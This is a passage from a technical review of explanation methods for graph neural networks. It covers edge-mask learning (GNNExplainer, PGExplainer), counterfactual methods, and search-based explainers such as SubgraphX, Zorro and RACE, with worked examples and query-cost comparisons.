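The experiments also show that explanation accuracy on planted motifs is a poor guide to how well the surrogate fits. On the synthetic dataset BA-Community, the surrogate matched the original model's labels on only 86.6% of nodes, its worst result. DnX's explanations were still 94.6% accurate, compared with 92.2% for PGM-Explainer's. Pereira and colleagues found that the surrogate confused the roles of nodes within a motif but could tell motif nodes from the rest, which was enough for high explanation accuracy.

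They then built a baseline that does not use the model. It ranks nodes by their entries in Ã<sup>3</sup>, which depend only on the graph's structure. Its accuracy was between 90.4% and 99.9% on the six synthetic datasets, which come from the papers on GNNExplainer and PGM-Explainer, and on average it beat every explainer they had tested on a graph convolutional network. High scores on these datasets, including those from 2020, are therefore weak evidence that an explainer has captured what the model does.

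Sufficiency fidelity is more informative here because it requires running the original model on the explanation. Pereira and colleagues count values closer to zero as better. On BA-Community, DnX, which had led in accuracy, scored −0.286, almost the same as PGM-Explainer's −0.290. On Tree-Cycles, where the surrogate matched 97.7% of the model's labels, DnX scored −0.230 and PGM-Explainer −0.677, even though PGM-Explainer had found more of the planted motif.

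## Learning an edge mask by gradient descent

RelEx learns its edge mask on a surrogate because it cannot access the original model's gradients. An explainer with those gradients can learn the mask on the original model. It gives every edge a number between 0 and 1, runs the model on the weighted graph, computes how a small change in each number would affect the output, and adjusts all the numbers at once. GNNExplainer brought this approach to graph networks in 2019. PGExplainer followed in 2020 with one network that produces masks for many graphs.

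### What GNNExplainer optimises

Ying and colleagues look for the subgraph that has the highest mutual information with the prediction. Mutual information measures how much knowing one thing reduces the uncertainty about another, with uncertainty expressed as entropy, H:

$$\max_{G_S}\ MI(Y,(G_S,X_S)) = H(Y) - H(Y \mid G=G_S, X=X_S)$$

Here Y is the predicted label, G<sub>S</sub> the subgraph and X<sub>S</sub> its node features. H(Y) is the same for every subgraph, so the best subgraph is the one that leaves the model's output least uncertain.

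A subgraph can maximise the objective even when the model's prediction for it differs from the original prediction. In the four-node graph, the probability of "yes" is 0 when no edges are present. The model is then certain of "no", so the empty graph has zero entropy and maximises the objective. Ying and colleagues avoid this problem in practice by minimising the negative log-probability of the class being explained.

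This loss is lower for subgraphs that raise the probability above its original value. Keeping only a–c preserves the original probability of 0.60 and gives a loss of 0.51. Keeping both a–c and c–d raises the probability to 0.90 and reduces the loss to 0.11. GNNExplainer's loss therefore favours the larger subgraph, although a–c alone is the factual explanation.

There are too many subgraphs to try them all, so GNNExplainer allows fractional edges. Each edge has a parameter M, which the sigmoid function σ converts to a mask value between 0 and 1. The loss becomes

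$$\min_M\ -\log P_\Phi\big(Y=y \mid G=A_c\odot\sigma(M),\ X=X_c\big)$$

where A<sub>c</sub> is the adjacency matrix of the computation graph, X<sub>c</sub> holds its features, and ⊙ multiplies the matrices entry by entry.

Ying and colleagues justify the fractional graph by treating each mask value as the probability that a random subgraph contains the edge. They want to minimise the average loss over such subgraphs, but they compute the loss once, on the average graph. They cite Jensen's inequality, which compares the average of a function with the function of an average, and describe this loss as an upper bound on the average loss, assuming convexity. However, the inequality makes it a lower bound if the loss is convex and an upper bound if it is concave. Ying and colleagues also say that the convexity assumption does not hold for neural networks, and they rely on their finding that the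 method works well in experiments.

The gap can be large. Suppose the four-node model uses mask values as weights when it averages messages. With a mask of 0.5 on every edge, the averages don't change, so the predicted probability stays at 0.60. If each edge is instead present with probability 0.5, all eight subgraphs are equally likely, and the model's predicted probability averages 0.39 across them.

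### The penalties and the loop

Two penalties push the mask towards a small, clear-cut explanation. He, Rafiey and colleagues (2025), in *Explaining GNN Explanations with Edge Gradients*, give the form that most implementations use. With ω<sub>e</sub> for the mask value of edge e and |E| for the number of edges, it is

$$\text{loss} = \text{prediction loss} + \lambda_s\sum_e \omega_e + \lambda_h H(\Omega)$$

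$$H(\Omega) = -\frac{1}{|E|}\sum_e\big[\omega_e\log\omega_e+(1-\omega_e)\log(1-\omega_e)\big]$$

The size penalty pushes every mask value down with the same force. The entropy penalty is highest at 0.5 and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each value towards whichever of 0 and 1 is nearer. He and colleagues point out that masks start at about 0.5 on average, where the entropy penalty has no slope. The prediction loss and the size penalty therefore determine the direction of the first step, and the entropy penalty then speeds up movement that way. This helps if the direction was right, but it can make an early mistake harder to reverse.

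Ying and colleagues ran the Adam optimiser for 100 to 300 steps per explanation, on computation graphs with fewer than 100 nodes, and report a learning rate of 0.001. Adam usually moves a parameter by no more than about the learning rate per step, so after 300 steps a mask value that started at 0.5 would still be between about 0.43 and 0.57. Either the experiments used a higher rate than the paper reports, or the explanations came from ranking values that were still close together. He and colleagues raised the rate to 0.5 in one experiment to make sure that the mask converged. Slow convergence may also have contributed to the unstable rankings that Di Mauro and colleagues found.

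GNNExplainer can learn a mask for node features at the same time. To avoid the ambiguity of replacing features with zero, it mixes the real value with a random value Z drawn from the data:

$$X = Z + (X_S - Z)\odot F$$

A feature keeps its real value if its mask value F is 1 and takes the random value if F is 0.

### From a soft mask to a subgraph

To extract a subgraph, Ying and colleagues remove the edges with the lowest mask values, using the highest threshold that leaves an explanation of the required size. For node classification, they keep only the connected part that contains the target. On synthetic datasets, they use the size of the planted motif, which someone explaining a real model would not know. On real datasets, they set the size to 10.

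The optimiser evaluates the model only on weighted graphs, so the extracted subgraph may not give the same prediction. The table shows three masks for the four-node graph, with a threshold of 0.5.

| Mask on a–b, a–c, c–d | Probability with the soft mask | Edges kept | Probability on the subgraph |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6, 1.0, 0.4 | 0.59 | a–b, a–c | 0.45 |
| 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 | 0.60 | none | 0.00 |
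| 0.0, 0.6, 1.0 | 0.975 | a–c, c–d | 0.90 |

The mask (0.6, 1.0, 0.4) preserves the prediction almost exactly, but thresholding it gives a subgraph that flips the label to "no". The soft mask lets through some of d's influence along c–d, which offsets the effect of b's low value. Thresholding removes c–d and returns a–b to full weight. A random start or an early stop could produce this mask, although further steps would lower the value on a–b.

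With a mask value of 0.1 on every edge, the probability is still 0.60 because only the ratios between mask values matter in this model. The size penalty could therefore shrink the whole mask without affecting the prediction. A fixed threshold would then remove every edge, and a threshold chosen by rank would depend on small differences between mask values.

The mask (0.0, 0.6, 1.0) gives a probability of 0.975, although none of the eight subgraphs gives more than 0.90. Reducing a–c to 0.6 lowers the weight of a's zero in c's average, so d's 8 counts for more. In a's average, c still has full weight because it is the only neighbour left. No real subgraph can weaken the edge in only one direction.

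Yuan and colleagues call this the "introduced evidence" problem, because any mask value other than 0 or 1 can add new meaning or noise to the graph. The prediction may then depend on what the mask added, as it does here. They note that GNNExplainer can't avoid the problem, because its masks remain soft even with the entropy penalty. Hard masks have no fractional values, but they change in jumps, so ordinary gradient descent can't optimise them.

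### When the mask follows the sign of the gradient

He and colleagues show that under some conditions GNNExplainer's result is close to that of a much simpler rule, Positive Gradients, which keeps every edge with a positive gradient and drops the rest. This rule needs one gradient computation instead of hundreds of optimisation steps.

They first prove it for a network that has one linear layer, which adds up the messages from a node's neighbours, has no bias terms and chooses between two classes. The raw score z for the predicted class is then the sum of one contribution from each neighbour. If these are 3, 0.5 and −1, the best subgraph keeps the first two neighbours and drops the third. Both remaining neighbours get a mask value of 1, although one contributes six times as much as the other.

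For deeper networks, the result covers one edge at a time:

- If ∂z/∂ω<sub>e</sub> is positive for every value of ω<sub>e</sub> from 0 to 1, the best mask value for that edge is 1.
- If the derivative is negative over the whole range, the best value is 0.

If the derivative is positive throughout, z rises with the mask value, so the probability of the predicted class is highest when the mask value is 1. The proof assumes two classes and no penalties.

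To test the rule, He and colleagues trained a one-layer linear network on graphs with 2,000 nodes, including 10 red and 10 blue ones. The task was to predict whether a node had more red or more blue neighbours. They turned off the entropy penalty and, to allow for the size penalty, counted a gradient as positive only if it exceeded 0.001. The average cosine similarity between GNNExplainer's masks and the rule's predictions was 0.998.

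Their "infection" test used a four-layer nonlinear network that predicted each node's distance from the nearest infected node. The similarity was 0.847. GNNExplainer ran for 100 steps at a learning rate of 0.003, so some of the disagreement may be due to masks that had not converged.

They also trained three architectures with one to five layers on five node-classification and three graph-classification datasets, and varied each edge's weight from 1 to 0 in steps of 0.05. In node classification, the gradient changed sign for a small percentage of edges. In graph classification, it changed sign for almost all of them, so the condition for the proof rarely held. GNNExplainer's masks still resembled the rule, possibly because the penalties push mask values towards 0 or 1 before the gradient changes sign.

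He and colleagues acknowledge another limit, which is that their analysis considers each edge separately. In the full four-node graph, the slopes of the probability are −0.15 for a–b and 0.075 for both a–c and c–d. Each slope keeps its sign when only that edge's weight varies and the others stay at 1, so the rule retains a–c and c–d. But once the mask on a–b reaches 0, the slope for a–c becomes negative. Lowering a–c from 1 to 0.6 then raises the probability from 0.90 to 0.975, even though deleting a–c would reduce it to 0. An optimiser that adjusts all the edges together can therefore leave a low value on an edge that is essential to the prediction.

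Under the sign rule, edges that count against a prediction and irrelevant edges both end up with mask values near 0, so GNNExplainer doesn't distinguish them. He and colleagues suggest running it again with the other class as the target, which finds the evidence against the prediction. In the red and blue test, subtracting the second mask from the first gave a result with a cosine similarity of 0.974 to the raw gradients. One gradient computation would have provided the same information, including how strongly each edge counts.

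### One network for many graphs

GNNExplainer has to start again for every prediction. Luo, Cheng and colleagues (2020), in *Parameterized Explainer for Graph Neural Network*, train a small network to produce the masks instead. Their method, PGExplainer, first runs the original model to obtain an embedding z for each node. For graph classification, the small network combines the embeddings of an edge's two endpoints into a score:

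$$\omega_{ij} = \mathrm{MLP}([z_i; z_j])$$

The MLP is an ordinary multi-layer network. For node classification, its input also includes the target node's embedding, because an edge may matter to one node's prediction but not to another's. The sigmoid of the score is the probability of keeping the edge.

Training requires sampled graphs, but a random choice between keeping and dropping an edge has no useful gradient. PGExplainer draws a random number ε between 0 and 1 and uses it to compute a fractional edge weight:

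$$\hat e_{ij} = \sigma\left(\frac{\log\varepsilon-\log(1-\varepsilon)+\omega_{ij}}{\tau}\right)$$

The randomness is now in ε, which does not depend on the small network, so gradients can pass through the formula to the score. A lower temperature τ pushes the weights closer to 0 or 1. An edge with a score of 1 has a 73% probability of being kept. If ε is 0.4, its weight is 0.997 at a temperature of 0.1, but 0.57 at 2 and 0.53 at 5.

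PGExplainer learns mostly from fractional graphs because its temperature, τ, stays fairly high during training. Luo, Cheng and colleagues found that relatively high temperatures worked well, and lowered τ from 5 to only 2. For an edge with a 50% chance of being kept, 98% of the weights drawn at a temperature of 2 lie between 0.1 and 0.9, compared with 11% at a temperature of 0.1. Edges with extreme scores get weights closer to 0 or 1. Yuan and colleagues describe PGExplainer's masks as approximately discrete and say that this largely alleviates the introduced evidence problem, which would be true at low temperatures but not at the ones PGExplainer uses.

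Its loss also differs from GNNExplainer's. For each training graph G and sampled graph Ĝ, it compares the probabilities of all classes c:

$$-\sum_c P_\Phi(c\mid G)\,\log P_\Phi(c\mid \hat G)$$

PGExplainer's loss is lowest when the sampled graph reproduces the original probabilities. In the four-node graph, keeping only a–c gives a loss of 0.67, and keeping both a–c and c–d gives 0.98. GNNExplainer's loss, however, is lower when both edges are kept. The two methods can therefore produce different explanations even with perfect optimisation, because PGExplainer's loss rewards preserving the model's confidence and GNNExplainer's rewards increasing it.

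After training, PGExplainer scores the edges of a new graph without further optimisation, and the highest-scoring edges form the explanation. Luo, Cheng and colleagues report that it ran up to 108 times as fast as GNNExplainer, not counting its training time. PGExplainer's AUC was up to 13.0% higher in node classification and up to 24.7% higher in graph classification. However, they measured AUC mostly against planted motifs, which Pereira and colleagues' baseline could find without using the model.

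Because PGExplainer scores all edges with one shared network, in graph classification it must give the same score to any two edges whose endpoints have the same embeddings. If a molecule contains two identical groups in equivalent positions and either one is enough for the prediction, PGExplainer can't select just one of them, whereas GNNExplainer can because it has a separate parameter for each edge.

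### Whether these methods are black-box

Ying and colleagues call GNNExplainer "model-agnostic" because of the architectures it covers, not the access it needs. Luo, Cheng and colleagues repeat the label, but group GNNExplainer with white-box methods that change the input or the hidden representations and observe the effect. Kakkad and colleagues define white-box explainers as those that need the model's parameters, embeddings or gradients. GNNExplainer and PGExplainer are both white-box under this definition. Papers that call either method black-box, as the NICE paper does with GNNExplainer, may mean that the method doesn't analyse the model's weights directly.

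| | GNNExplainer | PGExplainer, in training | PGExplainer, on a new graph |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractional edges | yes | yes | no |
| Gradients through the model | yes | yes | no |
| Node embeddings | no | yes | yes |

The last column matters if a model's owner is willing to train PGExplainer. The owner could then give users the trained explainer and the embeddings for each graph, without giving them gradients.

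A user with query-only access could approximate GNNExplainer if the model accepts fractional edges and returns precise probabilities. They would estimate the gradient by changing each edge weight slightly in turn and measuring how the model's output changes. With 100 edges, each optimisation step would take 101 queries, so 100 steps would take 10,100. This is close to the 10,000 samples GNNShap uses, so the method is feasible for small graphs. If the provider rounds probabilities to two decimal places, however, most small changes to an edge weight would not change the returned probability. PGExplainer has no such workaround because it needs embeddings that the model's outputs don't reveal.

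### Masks that flip the prediction

Changing the loss turns a mask into a counterfactual explanation. CF-GNNExplainer, published in 2022, learns which edges to delete so that the prediction changes. As De Sanctis, De Sanctis and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Edge Deletion*, describe it, the loss has two parts:

$$L(G,G') = L_{\text{pred}}(G,G') + \beta L_{\text{dist}}(G,G')$$

The prediction part of the loss moves the output away from the original class and becomes zero once the label has changed. The distance part penalises edits, with β controlling the strength of the penalty. CF-GNNExplainer cannot add edges because it multiplies the adjacency matrix by its mask. A missing edge stays at zero whatever the mask value, and the gradient for that mask entry is also zero.

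XPlore, the method that De Sanctis and colleagues propose, removes this restriction by adjusting the adjacency matrix itself. It can add or delete edges and change node features. It rounds each edge to 0 or 1 before running the model but ignores the rounding when it computes gradients. This keeps fractional edges out of the model but makes the gradients approximate. XPlore needs gradients through the model, so query access alone is not enough, even though the paper calls the model an "oracle".

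De Sanctis and colleagues tested XPlore on GCN models for 18 graph-classification datasets. The table shows validity, the percentage of graphs for which each method found a change that flipped the label. XPlore without feature changes can only add and delete edges.

| | CF-GNNExplainer | XPlore without feature changes | XPlore |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tree-Cycles | 50.0 | 99.7 | 100.0 |
| MUTAG | 10.1 | 45.7 | 67.6 |
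| BBBP (drug molecules) | 22.3 | 38.9 | 79.8 |
| Fingerprint | 24.5 | 26.1 | 94.7 |

Most of the gain comes from adding edges on Tree-Cycles and MUTAG, and from changing features on BBBP and Fingerprint. XPlore had the highest validity, or tied for it, on 17 of the 18 datasets. On the other, the film dataset IMDB, it reached 78.8%, compared with 86.1% for RSGG-CE, an earlier generative method.

Many of these counterfactuals are far from minimal. De Sanctis and colleagues divide the number of structural changes by the number of structural parts in the original graph. On COX2, a molecule dataset, this ratio was 7.7 for XPlore and 0.76 for CF-GNNExplainer. On MUTAG, XPlore had the lower ratio, 0.46 compared with 0.76. The large edits may come from how missing edges are initialized. Each starts at zero plus a little random noise, and the paper's main rule counts an edge as present if its value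 is above zero, so about half of the missing edges would be present at the start. The code in the appendix instead uses a threshold of 0.5, which would leave them out, so it isn't clear which rule the experiments used.

Feature changes can also introduce evidence. XPlore multiplies each feature by a learned number. If a 1 marks an atom as carbon and zeros rule out the other elements, XPlore can change the 1 to 0.7, but it can't turn the carbon into nitrogen because the zeros stay at zero. The resulting input flips the model's prediction but doesn't correspond to any molecule.

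A flipped label can also come from a mistake by the model. Tree-Cycles contains trees and graphs with cycles, and CF-GNNExplainer found counterfactuals only for the trees. Deleting edges from a tree can't create a cycle, yet the model changed its prediction to "cycle". These counterfactuals describe the model's behavior correctly but don't show what distinguishes the two classes. De Sanctis and colleagues attribute such flips to graphs unlike those in the training data, and found that XPlore's own counterfactuals sometimes have the same problem.

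## Searching for a subgraph by repeated queries

An explainer can score candidate subgraphs without a surrogate or a mask by running the original model on them. This is difficult because there are so many candidates. A molecule with 25 atoms and 26 bonds, about the average size in the drug dataset BBBP, has more than 67 million possible sets of bonds. Search methods differ mainly in which candidates they leave out.

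### Greedy edge deletion

The simplest search queries the model once for each possible single-edge deletion, makes the deletion that lowers the probability most, and repeats this on the remaining graph. To delete k of m edges, it needs

$$km - \frac{k(k-1)}{2}$$

queries. Deleting five of the molecule's 26 bonds takes 120 queries, while trying every set of five would take 65,780.

Greedy deletion fails when any one of several substructures is enough to produce the prediction. Suppose a model gives "mutagenic" a probability of 0.9 if a molecule contains at least one intact nitro group, and 0.1 otherwise. The molecule has two such groups, each with two nitrogen–oxygen bonds. Deleting any single bond leaves at least one group intact, so all 26 queries return 0.9. A search that stops when no single deletion lowers the probability would report that no bond matters. Testing pairs of bonds would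 solve the problem, but only four of the 325 pairs flip the prediction.

If the search instead breaks ties at random and continues, it takes 5.4 deletions on average to hit one of the nitro groups. The next round finds the other. The result contains about four irrelevant bonds, which the explainer can remove by restoring each deleted bond in turn and leaving it in place if the prediction stays flipped.

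Searching for a factual explanation is easier here. The explainer goes through the bonds once and deletes each one it can remove without changing the prediction from "mutagenic". After 26 queries, one complete nitro group remains. Which group remains depends on the order in which the explainer tries the bonds, and the result doesn't show that the other group would also have been enough.

The label can also flip and then change back during a search, as it does in the four-node graph if the explainer deletes c–d and then a–b. An explainer that checks the label only after its last deletion can miss a smaller counterfactual from earlier in the search.

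### SubgraphX

*On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2021) introduced SubgraphX, which searches for one connected group of nodes. It uses Monte Carlo tree search, a method from game-playing programs that favors moves that have led to good results. The root of the search tree is the whole input graph, and each move removes one node and its edges. If this splits the graph, SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece. Each iteration follows one path down the tree until the subgraph is small enough.

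For each move a from a tree position N, SubgraphX records how often it has chosen the move, C, and the average score of the final subgraphs it led to, Q. It also computes the score R of the subgraph directly after the move. It then chooses

$$a^*=\arg\max_a\ \left[Q(N,a)+\lambda R(N,a)\frac{\sqrt{\sum_b C(N,b)}}{1+C(N,a)}\right]$$

The second term favours moves with a high immediate score and few visits, and λ controls its weight. After the last iteration, the explanation is the highest-scoring subgraph among those where the search paths ended.

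On the first visit to a position, all the counts and Q are zero, so the rule as printed gives every move the same value and the code's tie-breaking determines the choice. Yuan and colleagues considered 12 moves per position, ran 20 iterations, and set λ to 10 for most models. If the moves have similar scores, the first 12 iterations each try a different move from the root, and the other eight each repeat one of those moves. Each path then includes at most two choices that depend on the scores. The final selection still uses the scores, but it compares at most 20 subgraphs.

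The score is an estimate of the subgraph's Shapley value, with the whole subgraph as one player and each nearby node outside it as another. SubgraphX samples T coalitions B of the outside nodes and averages the subgraph's contribution to them:

$$\mathrm{Score}(S)=\frac1T\sum_{t=1}^{T}\big[f(B_t\cup S)-f(B_t)\big]$$

In a model with L layers, only nodes within L hops of the subgraph can join a coalition. SubgraphX sets the features of absent nodes to zero but leaves their edges in place, because Yuan and colleagues consider graph models very sensitive to structural changes.

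This score handles the two nitro groups better than single deletions do. Suppose all the atoms are within L hops of each other. In a random order of players, the first group comes after all three atoms of the second a quarter of the time, and then it adds nothing. Otherwise it adds 0.8, so its score is 0.75 × 0.8 = 0.6. An atom that belongs to neither group scores zero.

However, zeroing features can hide effects of the structure. In the four-node graph, b contributes 0.15, c 0.30 and d 0.15, whichever other nodes are present, so the subgraphs {a, b, c} and {a, c, d} have the same score of 0.45. But when the explainer submits each subgraph alone, the model gives "yes" a probability of 0.45 for {a, b, c}, which flips the label, and 0.90 for {a, c, d}, which strengthens it.

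On 50 BBBP molecules, SubgraphX had a deletion fidelity of 0.55, compared with 0.19 for GNNExplainer and 0.18 for PGExplainer. Yuan and colleagues computed fidelity by setting node features to zero, which is also how SubgraphX removes nodes during scoring. This match may explain some of SubgraphX's lead, since Di Mauro and colleagues found that edge rankings tend to do best when evaluated with the same removal method used to produce them.

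### What connectedness buys and what it hides

Yuan and colleagues require connected explanations because they find disconnected nodes hard to understand. They do not test this with users, although it is plausible for chemists, who think in functional groups. The requirement also makes the search much smaller. A chain of 20 nodes has 1,048,575 non-empty sets of nodes, but only 210 of them are connected.

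In node classification, requiring the subgraph to be connected has little downside. Information has to travel along a path to reach the target node, so a connected subgraph around the target can include everything that affects the prediction. It may also have to include some nodes that only pass messages on.

Graph classification is different, because the readout can combine parts of the graph that never exchange messages. Suppose a chain of ten carbon atoms separates the two nitro groups, and a second model predicts "mutagenic" only if both groups are present. The smallest connected subgraph that contains both groups has 16 atoms, ten of them irrelevant. If the limit is 14 atoms, as in one of Yuan and colleagues' tests, no candidate contains both groups. Pruning any atom in the chain also discards at least one whole group, since SubgraphX keeps only the largest piece.

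The score can also fail to reflect the second group. If the groups are more than L hops apart, the second group cannot join a coalition with the first, so the second group's features are zero in every query used to score the first. The first group then contributes nothing in any sample and scores zero. The second group scores zero for the same reason. Without the limit to nearby nodes, each group would score 0.2.

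For the model that needs only one group, the same limit raises the first group's score from 0.6 to 0.8, because its distant backup is always absent. This makes the explanation look stronger but hides the backup.

Two more queries can help check the subgraph that a search returns. If the subgraph alone does not preserve the prediction, the model may also need another part of the graph. If deleting the subgraph does not change the prediction, another part of the graph may be enough to produce it. Neither result is conclusive, because the pruned graph may be unlike the graphs the model was trained on.

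### Zorro

Funke, Khosla and colleagues (2023), in *Zorro*, drop the requirement that the explanation be connected and select nodes and features instead of a subgraph. Their explainer, also called Zorro, is for node classification. It asks how often the model would still predict the same label if everything outside the explanation were random. For a selection S of nodes and features, the score is

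$$F(S)=\mathbb{E}_Z\big[\mathbf{1}\{\Phi(X)=\Phi(X\odot M_S+Z\odot(1-M_S))\}\big]$$

Here M<sub>S</sub> is 1 for the selected features of the selected nodes and 0 elsewhere. Z holds random replacements, which Zorro draws from the values each feature takes in the dataset. The graph's edges don't change. Funke and colleagues call this score RDT-Fidelity, after rate-distortion theory, which studies how far a signal can be compressed before too much is lost.

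They use noise because a fixed replacement can make a poor explanation look sufficient. In their example, a model predicts class 1 if the features of four nodes add up to zero or more. Replacing every feature with zero preserves the prediction, so the empty explanation seems sufficient. But the prediction changes if one of the replacements is −1 and the rest are still zero.

Zorro first scores each node with all features selected, and each feature with all nodes selected. It starts with the highest-scoring node or feature. At each step, it tests only the ten highest-ranked remaining nodes and the ten highest-ranked remaining features, and adds the one that gives the highest score. It stops when the score reaches a threshold τ.

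The four-node graph has only one feature, so Zorro only has to choose nodes. If the replacements are 0, 2, 4 and 8 with equal probability, the scores are:

| Nodes with their real value | none | c | c, d | b, c, d |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of samples that keep the label "yes" | 0.85 | 0.91 | 0.94 | 1.00 |

Zorro returns c alone with τ at 0.85, and b, c and d with τ at 0.98. The empty explanation already scores 0.85, because this model predicts "yes" for most random inputs. The score is therefore hard to interpret without comparing it to the empty explanation's score. On the three citation networks that Funke and colleagues tested, the empty explanation scored between 0.15 and 0.42, so high scores there are more informative.

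Zorro estimates each score from 100 random samples. For a score near 0.9, the standard error is 0.03, which is larger than many of the differences between candidates. Choosing the highest of several noisy estimates also overstates the chosen score on average. With τ at 0.98, Funke and colleagues' explanations averaged only 0.96 to 0.97 in the final evaluation, slightly below the level their theorem guarantees for the estimate.

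Fewer samples make this much worse, according to the appendix of an earlier version, *Zorro* (2021). With ten samples per score and τ at 0.98, the explanations on Cora scored 0.88 when checked with 100 samples. They were also larger; at τ = 0.85, using ten samples instead of 100 raised the typical number of selected features from about 7 to about 80.

The same appendix reports a search for several explanations of one prediction. After finding one, Zorro searches again among the nodes or features it has not used. About half of the 300 nodes tested had two to ten non-overlapping explanations. Some of these use different features of the same nodes, so they are not all separate parts of the graph. Still, backups like the second nitro group seem to be common in real models, so a single sufficient explanation often leaves out others that would also be sufficient.

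### Exact search over relations

Exhaustive search becomes practical if the units are large enough. *RACE* (Yao and Zhao, 2026) applies it to graphs with several types of edge, called relations. In a network of research papers, for example, one relation might link papers with a shared author and another those with shared keywords. RACE deletes all the edges of one or more relations and checks whether the prediction for a node flips. With K relations there are 2<sup>K</sup> combinations, and running the model once on each combination tests every node in the graph at once.

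For each node, RACE returns the smallest set of relations whose deletion flips the prediction. It breaks ties by the share of nearby edges deleted, and then by how decisively the prediction flips. If no set flips the prediction, it reports that the problem is infeasible. Both results are exact for the given model. Because the search includes combinations, it would find two relations that can each sustain the prediction alone, which deleting one relation at a time would miss.

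On the three main datasets, deleting whole relations flipped the prediction for only 17% to 34% of correctly classified nodes, so the search reported most cases as infeasible. These datasets have two relations each, which gave the search only three non-empty sets to try. With a four-relation version of one dataset, the share of flipped predictions rose from 17% to 27%. Deleting selected edges can still flip a prediction when the search reports a case as infeasible. On Cora, it did so for another 15% of nodes for which no whole-relation deletion worked.

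Deleting whole relations also removes 57% to 84% of the edges near the target on average. RACE therefore tries restoring the edges one at a time, keeps each restored edge if the prediction stays flipped, and repeats this until no single edge can be restored without undoing the flip. This reduced the average share of deleted edges to between 11% and 31%.

The final edge set comes with a certificate that restoring any one edge would undo the flip, but a smaller set may exist. In an example by Yao and Zhao, deleting edges a and b flips the prediction and restoring either one undoes the flip, but deleting only a third edge, c, would also have worked. They checked 120 instances that were small enough to search completely, of which 107 had a solution. RACE found the true minimum in 102 of these and used one extra edge in the other five. On the larger datasets, the restoration step often ran out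 of its budget of 128 model runs, and only 35% to 83% of the successful explanations received the certificate.

In half of the 120 small instances, deleting one more edge could undo a flip, so this behaviour is not peculiar to the four-node graph.

Yao and Zhao report that RACE flips more predictions than any of the methods they compared it with. The strongest of these was CF², the mask-learning method from *Learning and Evaluating Graph Neural Network Explanations*. The table shows the percentage of nodes whose predictions each method flipped.

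| | ACM | Cora | ogbn-mag |
|---|---|---|---|
| RACE's relation search alone | 18.2 | 33.7 | 16.7 |
| CF² | 21.6 | 45.8 | 16.8 |
| RACE with fallback | 22.4 | 48.4 | 18.2 |

The combined method falls back on CF² for infeasible nodes, so it could hardly have done worse than CF². By itself, the relation search flipped fewer predictions on all three datasets. Its advantage is that it identifies which type of relation the prediction depends on and always gives the same answer for the same model.

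The smallest set is not always the most informative. On synthetic graphs with ten relations, exact search in 15% of cases picked the relation that had generated the labels, compared with 29% for a greedy search that tried the relations with the largest effects first. Yao and Zhao explain that exact search selects a noise relation if deleting it also flips the prediction while removing fewer edges.

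### Edges that matter together

Most graphs have only one type of edge, so an explainer has to form larger units in another way. Chen, Xia and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Faithful Graph Explanations with Synergistic Edge Effects via Granular Balls*, published in July, group nearby nodes into clusters that they call granular balls. Their explainer, SeeExplainer, starts with the √n nodes that have the most neighbours and assigns every other node to one of them by a breadth-first search. It then considers splitting each ball in two. If Q is the number of edges in a ball divided by the number of nodes, it makes the split when

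$$Q(\text{part 1})+Q(\text{part 2})>Q(\text{ball})$$

Next, it deletes each ball and each edge between balls, one at a time. The explanation consists of every ball or edge whose deletion lowers the output more than the average single-edge deletion does.

Chen and colleagues want to capture edges with a larger effect together than separately, and give the bonds of a nitro group as an example. But if a model needs every bond in a group, deleting any one of them already causes the full drop. Deleting edges together has a larger effect than the sum of the single deletions when the edges can substitute for each other. SeeExplainer can therefore detect such edges within a ball. It would still miss the two nitro groups if they were in different balls, because it never deletes two balls together.

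The splitting rule also suits dense clusters better than molecules. A six-atom ring has six edges, so its Q is 1. Splitting it into two chains of three raises the total to 2/3 + 2/3 = 1.33, so SeeExplainer would break up a benzene ring, whose six carbon atoms Muschalik and colleagues found to matter together. A fully connected group of six nodes stays whole because its Q is 2.5 and its two halves would total only 2.

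Chen and colleagues measured deletion fidelity minus sufficiency fidelity on ten datasets, using both GIN and GCN models. SeeExplainer had the highest score in all 20 comparisons. On Mutagenicity with GIN, for example, it scored 78.6, and the next best method scored 55.6. They did not include SubgraphX in the comparison.

The comparison may favour SeeExplainer because it does not hold explanation size fixed. The scores are averages over five sparsity levels, from 0.5 to 0.9, but SeeExplainer has no size setting and returns the same subgraph at every level. A large explanation tends to do well on both parts of this measure. Without the sizes of SeeExplainer's explanations, it is unclear how much grouping edges helps.

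### Queries, time and access

The 25-atom molecule allows a rough comparison of query counts. SubgraphX needs 200 queries per score because it compares the output with and without the subgraph for each of 100 samples. The *SubgraphX* documentation for DGL, a graph-learning library, lists as defaults the original experiments' 12 moves, 20 iterations and 100 samples, with a minimum of three nodes. If no pruning splits the molecule, one path from 25 atoms to three requires 228 scores, or 45,600 queries. Twenty such paths require 912,000 queries. The total would be lower if the code stored earlier scores or the molecule split early.

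Suppose Zorro explains a target whose computation graph is the molecule, and each atom has nine features. Ranking the 25 nodes and nine features takes 3,400 queries. Zorro then tests at most 19 candidates for each further addition, so a six-element explanation takes at most 12,900 queries in total. Ranking takes far more queries when there are many features. Cora has 1,433, so Zorro needs about 145,000 queries for a typical target before it selects anything.

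| | Queries for the molecule | Access to the model |
|---|---|---|
| Greedy deletion | 120 for five bonds | probabilities |
| SubgraphX | up to 912,000 | probabilities, number of layers |
| Zorro | up to 12,900 for six elements | labels, number of layers |
| RACE, relation search only | 8 if there are three bond types | outputs, control of messages |
| SeeExplainer | up to 52 | probabilities or raw class scores |

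Zorro needs the least access to the model, only the predicted label, although the user must also have realistic feature values for the noise. RACE's relation search uses no gradients, but it performs deletions by suppressing messages, which leaves the attention weights on the remaining edges unchanged. A user with query-only access could run the same search with structural deletion but might get different answers. RACE's edge-level step uses gradients to decide the order in which to restore edges, and its fallback uses them to learn a mask.

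At a hundredth of a second per query, 912,000 queries would take about two and a half hours, and greedy deletion about one second. Running many graphs in parallel is much faster, however. Yuan and colleagues report an average of 78 seconds per BBBP molecule for SubgraphX and 16 seconds for GNNExplainer. SubgraphX took 865 seconds when it wasn't limited to nearby nodes, but that version also used ten times as many samples per score, which could account for most of the difference.

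*Zorro* reports that SubgraphX was much slower in a test on a synthetic dataset with planted house-shaped motifs.

| | Seconds per explanation | Precision |
|---|---|---|
| SubgraphX | 4,895 | 0.72 |
| PGM-Explainer | 32 | 0.75 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.98 | 15 | 0.90 |
| Zorro, τ = 0.85 | 7 | 0.95 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.3 | 0.40 |
| Plain gradients | 0.01 | 0.87 |

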